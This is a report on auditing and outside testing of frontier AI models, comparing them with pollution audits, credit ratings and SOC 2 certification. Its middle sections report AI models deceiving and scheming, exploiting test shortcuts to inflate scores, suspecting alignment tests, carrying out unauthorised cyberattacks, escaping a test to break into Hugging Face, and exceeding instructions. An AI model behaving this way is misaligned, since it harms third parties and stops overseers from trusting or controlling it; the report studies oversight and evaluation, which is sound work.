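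This result is encouraging for AI management standards, which also certify procedures. But the sites were not assigned certificates at random, and a company might apply around the time it hires a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. The result also may not hold elsewhere, since certification to the same standard in Spain and Iran has shown only a weak relationship with accident rates, or none.

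In a randomised trial of factory enforcement, a group of multinational buyers pressed some of their suppliers to obey a law requiring safety committees, and those factories became more compliant than the others. The trial tested pressure from customers, however, rather than a certificate that the factory had bought. *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* (Boudreau, 2024) discusses the possibility that the intervention changes how truthfully people report, which could also affect trials of AI tools. The comparison is still sound if every factory exaggerates its compliance equally, but if factories under pressure learn to exaggerate more, the pressure will look more effective than it is. Gujarat's researchers largely avoided this problem by measuring pollution themselves.

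### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A company or bank that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The agency therefore has a reason to please the issuer, although it is investors who rely on the rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang looked at one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments backed by pools of debt. The agency's surveillance team judged the obligations more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

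These studies examine how accurate the ratings were. They don't show that ratings improved borrowers' conduct or that agencies reliably identified borrowers who were already sound. They do support the idea that payment can distort a professional assessor's judgement, even in a market with a few large, well-known firms.

An issuer can also get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate a bond's risk of default at 3, 5 and 7 per cent, and the true figure is 5. If the issuer sees all three estimates and pays only for the one it publishes, investors will see only the 3 per cent estimate. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, which makes shopping for ratings more expensive. An AI developer could likewise commission several evaluations and publish only the best. Upfront payment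 would not stop a rich developer, but a public register of every evaluation it commissioned would show which ones it had not published.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve dispute

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect its systems and customers' data, such as who can log in and how staff handle a security breach. One type covers the design of the controls at a single date, and a fuller type also tests whether they worked over several months. Business customers often demand a report before they buy software. Chio, who runs a company that sells tools for assessing suppliers, says buyers tend to treat a positive report as a sign that they need not look deeper.

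In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused a start-up of the same name of faking this process. The company sells software that helps clients prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments. The writer alleged that it produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that rubber-stamped them, and told clients they had complied fully when they had skipped major requirements.

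Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue reports and that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. Customers can choose their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. Delve describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and says that reports resemble each other because they follow the same standards. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the accusations relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

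In early April, Delve and its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, parted ways. According to a summary of press coverage by the Mexican university UDLAP, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which concedes poor quality but not fabrication. Delve also said an intruder posing as a customer had breached its systems, according to a timeline republished by Infinity Compliance. Analytics Drift, in an undated article, said no regulator or professional body had taken formal action, so the central allegations remain unproven.

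Even the arrangement Delve itself describes is weak. The customer receives a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. Auditors in the network also depend on Delve for referrals, so they have a reason to please it, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the plants. Back-checks, in which an accountant with no connection to Delve retests the controls in a random fifth of the reports, could help settle the dispute. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable, which gives them a reason to pay for such checks.

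The dispute cannot show whether a genuine SOC 2 report makes a company more secure. Testing that would require comparing security breaches at similar companies with and without such a report, as Viswanathan and colleagues did for injuries.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gujarat's back-checks worked because pollution has an agreed physical measure. Two teams with the same equipment at the same chimney should get similar readings, so a consistent difference suggests that someone is cheating.

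AI evaluators often have no such measure. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 1,000 questions and judges 20 of the answers harmful. Two weeks later, a second team asks it 1,000 questions and judges 50 harmful. The auditor may have been lenient, but the second team may have asked harder questions or defined harm more broadly, or the developer may have updated the assistant.

Some of this could be fixed if the developer kept a frozen copy of the version the auditor tested, and the auditor kept the questions, answers and marking rules. The second team could then repeat a random fifth of the test. Software is easier to recheck than a factory, because nobody can remeasure the smoke a factory emitted last week. Repeating part of the test would catch invented results and careless marking, but it would not show whether the auditor had asked the right questions.

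Bonuses for accuracy would be riskier in AI audits than in Gujarat. Where there is no agreed right answer, a bonus for matching the back-check rewards an auditor for predicting the checker's opinion. If both overlook the same kind of harm, the auditor still earns the full bonus.

AI systems may also change faster than auditors can check them. A developer that releases a new version every month will replace the version covered by an annual audit long before the next one. Audits tied to major releases would help, but a deployer can change a system's behaviour between releases by altering its instructions or cut-off score.

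Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all take the same measurements. AI evaluators often specialise and may need weeks to understand a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A regulator would also need a list of qualified firms to draw from, which is one argument for accrediting AI auditors.

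The consequences of a bad result may be the most important difference. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants in the year before the trial, and even so, only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much. New York's hiring law has no penalty for a low impact ratio, so Gujarat's reforms would probably do little for applicants there. Meta paid for its own reviewer, but it also had binding targets to meet.

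A later experiment in Gujarat shows how much adding consequences to monitoring can reduce pollution. J-PAL describes 344 factories in Surat that were already installing devices to send the regulator continuous readings of their particle emissions. Researchers randomly assigned half to a market in which factories trade permits to pollute, so each extra unit of pollution had a price. Those factories emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others, which stayed under the ordinary rules.

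## What outside testing of frontier models has changed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Outside testers of these models rarely have powers like the Gujarat regulator's behind them. Developers usually decide whether to invite them and what to do about the results.

METR, a non-profit, measures how much work an AI system can do by itself. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and SecureBio studies biological risks. The British and American governments have their own testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

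These are some of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Tester and access | Finding | What the developer changed | Outside re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, spring 2025 | Apollo, with an early version | Frequent deception; advice not to deploy | Trained the model further | Not by Apollo |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI, with the product | Two security flaws | Fixed both | None reported |
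| gpt-oss, summer 2025 | Several assessors, with OpenAI's methods and results | Gaps in a worst-case test | Revised the test | Does not apply |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | METR, with the model | Cheating had inflated its score | None reported; METR lowered its estimate | Does not apply |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI, with the safeguards on | A general weakness in the safeguards | Strengthened the safeguards | AISI could not check the final version |
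| Models in the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, on site for six days | How the models had behaved | Security, monitoring and training | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI, in simulations | More unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models | None reported | Does not apply |

### Fixes to models and safeguards

Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic disclosed this in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. It explained that the early version was too ready to follow harmful instructions, a fault its own staff had also found and reduced. Anthropic did not ask Apollo to test the version it released.

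Anthropic released a different version of the model from the one Apollo had objected to. It is uncertain how much Apollo contributed to the change, because Anthropic had found similar failures itself and would have kept training an early version anyway. Apollo did not run a second test, so the evidence that the deception had declined comes from Anthropic.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the government institutes had found in their products. CAISI reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies. Anthropic said that one discovery by the institutes led it to restructure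 its safeguards rather than patch a single fault.

These are among the clearest examples of outside testing changing products that people use, though both companies chose which examples to describe. Security flaws suit this kind of testing because there is little room to dispute whether an attack works.

The outcome is less clear for GPT-5.5. AISI took six hours to find a general weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testing campaign had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious weakness verified by then. AISI could not run the tests it needed to check that version.

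Fixing the known weaknesses may leave others. Suppose a safeguard has ten weaknesses and testers find four. If the developer fixes those four, the safeguard will score 100 per cent on a re-test that repeats the same attacks, although six weaknesses remain. AISI would have produced much better evidence by searching the final version afresh.

### Changes to methods, scores and wording

Some outside work improves a measurement without changing the model. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI retrained them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so the company asked assessors to review its methods over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the assessors' advice changed the final procedure.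 OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations, which developers rarely do.

METR's work on GPT-5.4 changed the estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would take. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about six hours. The correction would be useful to a customer planning to give the model a day's work, although the model itself did not change.

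The result of Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly. However, in 52 per cent of those tests, and in none of the comparison tests, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI reports both findings in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) and accepts that the second is a reason for caution. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently with a customer.

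GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a developer and an outside tester can form opposite impressions of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised tasks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

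AISI reported 25 days after Astra's release that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra carried out such attacks in a minority of cases even when AISI had made the limits of the task explicit. It describes Apollo's results as mixed. Among the better ones, Astra falsified data at a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol.

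OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model may misbehave less in ordinary coding and more in a simulated cyberattack. An average over coding tasks would not show the increase. AISI noted that Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. But Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing, found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had described as real.

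OpenAI edited the system card several times after the launch. On 9 September it added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in how it ran the tests. These edits make the card more useful to a careful buyer, but OpenAI does not attribute them to outside testers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

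In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved.

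Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data. They eventually received about 1,300 records of individual models' actions and reasoning. This was unusually good access, but it was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they described as often unreliable.

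OpenAI also limited what the investigators could cover. It set the dates and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. METR could describe how the models had misbehaved, but could not say whether OpenAI's response would prevent another incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's response, which includes stricter separation of its test systems from the internet and new training to make models stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools during training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance what happens after such an alert, a decision most commercial monitoring products leave to the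 customer.

OpenAI later adapted its internal monitoring for customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools, so part of the response reached a product on sale. METR's review probably contributed only a little to this. The break-in gave OpenAI an obvious reason to act, and the company published its plans on the same day as METR's report without attributing them to the review. METR does say its work partly informed OpenAI's account of the incident.

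METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. It also reports that METR has urged the companies to keep systematic logs and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation.

### How access and time limit a test

A tester who can only type questions into a model will miss faults that someone with access to its inner workings could find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access to make these differences easier to describe:

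| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ask questions and read the answers | Also see some internal values and retrain the model on chosen data | Full access to internal values and more freedom in retraining |
| Information about safeguards | A list of them | Also their settings and measured performance | Also direct access to the safety filters |
| When it might be enough | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

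AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, can include more than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI gave some GPT-5 testers early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning. This still counts as black-box access because the testers could not examine the model's internal calculations.

Even this limited access can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on one of OpenAI's own tests of laboratory knowledge, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Many of the answers marked wrong were refusals, and if every refusal had hidden a correct answer, the score would have been 90 per cent. A tester can find the true figure only with a version trained not to refuse, and OpenAI gave SecureBio one for its tests of Astra.

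Access to a model cannot fully replace information about it. A tester may find that a model fails a task without knowing whether the developer's staff got it to succeed with better methods. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance has some value, but METR could have checked it only by seeing those results.

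Testers are often short of time too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little chance to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. A team that has time for 500 attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With four times as long, the team could make 2,000 attempts, and the chance would rise to about 86 per cent. AISI found a fault in GPT-5.5 in six hours, so a short test can be enough to find one, but finding nothing in a short test is much weaker evidence that the model has no faults.

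During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the tester ends up describing a version that nobody will use. Deeper access creates security risks, which Hurel and colleagues sort into seven categories, including theft of the model and accidental exposure of confidential material. They want testers and developers to share responsibility for reducing these risks. Google supported their project, and developers have a commercial reason to stress such dangers. However, an AISI test in July 2026 showed that testing can harm outsiders.

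AISI gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. In ten of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. Evaluators therefore need good safeguards of their own when they ask for a model with its safeguards removed.

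### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports. A test may estimate the most a model can do, measure how well its safeguards resist attack, or compare several models. The right test conditions depend on which of these is the aim. A fair comparison needs the same tools and budget for every model, but those conditions may prevent one model from doing its best.

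The software around a model, called a harness, supplies its tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. A model that fails a long task with a basic harness may succeed with a better one. Results also depend on how much text the model is allowed to process. In one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising that limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested, so the result was a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

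OpenAI also recommends reporting the average cost of a successful attack. If only 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each costs $10, an attacker would pay about $500 on average for one success, which would be cheap for some crimes.

OpenAI also advises evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. The advice is sensible, and METR's revised estimate for GPT-5.4 shows why it matters. Following it would also help with re-tests, since nobody can tell whether a repair worked if the second test used a different harness or budget. However, OpenAI is advising the people who test its products, and it wants them to include a baseline test with Codex, its coding software. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but evaluators still have to be free to choose tests that OpenAI would not recommend.

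### Permission to publish

OpenAI requires testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Its published contract terms also require them to get its written approval before publishing research from the work. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and anything an unreleased model produces. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on a result. However, the published clauses do not limit its grounds for refusing approval.

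The auditors of the hiring company pymetrics had stronger rights, because the company could not block their report. A frontier developer has more to lose from a leak, for example of details about a weakness it has not yet fixed. Delaying publication by a few weeks would deal with many such cases without giving the developer a veto.

METR and OpenAI agreed at the start of the Hugging Face investigation that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

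METR said that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgement while drafting and editing the report, but stood by its conclusions. METR was under this pressure to keep a developer willing to cooperate even though it had accepted no fee.

### A release stopped by internal tests

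None of the outside tests in the table led a developer to cancel a release, but OpenAI's internal tests did. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jackson reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions while trying to finish a task. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model for future versions while it worked on these faults.

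Cancelling a release has a more certain effect than repairing a safeguard, because no customer uses the faulty product. Unlike most outside testers, internal testers can see the model throughout its development and have colleagues who can change it or delay the launch. The case suggests a test has more influence when someone with authority has already agreed to act on a bad result.

There is still a case for outside testing because OpenAI's decision is hard to check. The company chose the tests and the standard, and outsiders have to rely on its explanation. Jackson thinks the company probably made the right choice but argues that the choice should not be left to it, since a developer loses customers by delaying and its rivals may be less cautious. Some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems.

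Outside testing may have had some influence. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day and described a similar tendency to go beyond authorised limits. OpenAI had probably decided before then, but it may have seen the findings before they were published. To find out whether a later version fixes the faults, an outside tester would need to run the same tests on it and on GPT-6.1 Astra.

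### Which cases become public

Published cases probably make outside testing look more effective than it is. Suppose testers report 20 faults to each of two developers. If one fixes 18 and the other fixes five, but each describes five repairs on its website, the public cannot tell them apart. The number of recommendations a developer received and rejected would be more informative than another example of a fault fixed quickly.

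A bias also runs in the opposite direction, because a developer may quietly change a model after a private warning, and a tester bound by a non-disclosure agreement cannot take credit for the change. Both biases are hard to measure. AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are useful partly because they were awkward for OpenAI and became public anyway.

Much of the best evidence also comes from testing that developers did not buy in the ordinary sense. AISI and CAISI are government bodies. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. Its public account does not list which assessors accepted payment for each test.

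A commercial firm might do just as well with the same access, but a developer may take a government institute more seriously because ministers can propose new laws. The developer may also find an institute harder to drop than a supplier whose contract is ending. The fixes that followed CAISI's and AISI's reports are therefore good evidence that capable outsiders can improve a frontier model's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a developer would respond the same way to a firm it had hired.

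### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the data mean. In October 2026, this dependence became part of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say what the information was.

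Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems' behaviour can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

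The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. Settling the matter would require seeing the messages and the rules in force when the researchers sent them.

The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. If employees become afraid to answer an evaluator's questions, the evaluator could learn less even with the same formal access. But if OpenAI's account is right, ignoring the breach could have made the company more reluctant to share sensitive material with evaluators.

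## The market for frontier safety evaluation

Governments and non-profits have done most of the outside testing of frontier models so far, often without charging the developer. Commercial firms are now entering the market. Six large AI companies have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and several accounting and security firms already sell services that these companies might accept.

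### Sellers, buyers and money

Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have the most experience with frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most testers had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers did not always name the testers they had used, which makes it hard for other buyers to find or judge them.

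Accounting and security firms have less experience of testing models but have long examined companies' internal controls, and the company they examine usually pays. PwC sells assurance over AI systems to businesses whose boards, regulators and customers want it. According to Bramwell, in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, KPMG's services include monitoring the behaviour of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database). Firms new to this work can use Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which gives auditors procedures for checking the controls of companies that develop and train models.

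The size of the market is uncertain. The UK government's figure of £1.01 billion for British AI assurance covers everything from bias audits to monitoring software, and there seems to be no independent figure for frontier models alone. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit of a frontier system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If each of the six companies bought one audit a year, the total would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million for limited audits and at least $6 million for thorough ones. Large developers may need several audits each, but most assurance firms could probably earn more by certifying the many products that other companies build on frontier models.

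These estimates may be too low. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its short investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and some limited audits cost that much in total. A commercial firm would have to add the cost of access to its bill or ask the developer for free access, which would give the developer another way to influence the work.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

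AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report each year, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the tests every quarter. The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

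This is closer to a test of behaviour than a certificate for management procedures. But the vendor chooses both the agent to submit and the auditor. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also points out that vendors can satisfy some of the judgement-based safety and society controls with documents alone.

KPMG became a customer in August (KPMG, 2026). AIUC-1 testers ran more than 900 tests on one of its agents, checking for invented facts, harmful content and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. KPMG's announcement does not give the number of failures or describe any change that followed, so it is evidence that the agent was tested but not that it improved. It also lists other certified companies, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A certificate for a product like these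 covers one agent and would be a poor substitute for evaluating the underlying frontier model, which thousands of other products may also use.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint service with the AICPA, the American accountancy body that governs SOC 2 reports. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The service combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's general controls with AIUC-1's tests of the agent. These cover different risks, so together they should be more informative than either alone. But it is still unknown how much a SOC 2 report improves security, and a customer who sees both may assume that everything has been checked.

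AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this with issuer-paid credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed.

That reply is stronger when the likely claims are larger. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 by certifying a doubtful agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $10,000, so AIUC comes out ahead on average by certifying it. If the claim were $10 million, the expected loss would be $100,000 and AIUC would do better to refuse. Insurance also gives AIUC no financial reason to worry about harms that its policies exclude.

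### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
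2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

On paper, the accord goes further than New York's hiring law, which lets an employer publish a poor result and do nothing. Under the accord, a company is expected to fix problems, but it decides what needs fixing.

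The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

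Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. If each company writes its own minimum standards, the auditor may confirm only that the company did what it had chosen to do. Crime laboratories could similarly comply with the standard for DNA software without ever deciding how many errors were too many. An auditor that helps write the standards would then have to judge its own advice.

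The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could mean one review of documents and a few interviews. Monitoring a model's safety suggests regular access to the model itself, which would cost much more and need different staff.

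The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment rather than a fine. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms. Meta's weaker results for job and credit ads, where its commitment was voluntary, are a reason to doubt that self-policing will work. The accord has one practical advantage over New York's law: everybody knows which six companies are supposed to have an auditor. It also leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators may eventually make the measures binding.

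### Other rules that create demand

Federal testing could reduce demand for private evaluators or help them avoid repeating work. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which the government can vet advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday (2026)). In September a group of advocates asked the White House to publish the framework, which was still confidential (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). While it stays secret, buyers of private evaluations cannot tell which risks the government has already examined, or how well.

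Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a developer from hiring one. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

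Companies that buy an evaluation only to satisfy the law will probably limit it to the risks the law covers. Brundage and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, while the European code covers them partially.

### Who counts as independent

Schellman audits companies' security controls. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and an outside check on the assessors' work.

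Desai's criticism is sound, but Schellman would benefit if developers acted on it. The firm sells accredited AI assurance and was the first auditor AIUC accredited. Under their partnership, Schellman collects the audit evidence and offers guidance on certification. Strict rules on professional accreditation could favour established audit firms over a research group that is better at finding dangerous behaviour in models. Desai also accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, and that an audit too expensive for small developers would leave gaps.

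Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American regulator that inspects financial auditors. Firms in the market would then not be left to decide who qualifies as an auditor. However, this paper also has authors with a financial interest in the outcome, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if frontier audits became normal.

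### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how confident a reader can be in the result. (The AL1 to AL3 scale described earlier covers only what a tester is allowed to see.)

| | Time | What the auditor gets | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
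| AAL-2 | Several months | Some of the model's internal workings; logs, decision records and interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; power to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
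| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams; checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with enough investment and that nobody could yet deliver the two higher levels.

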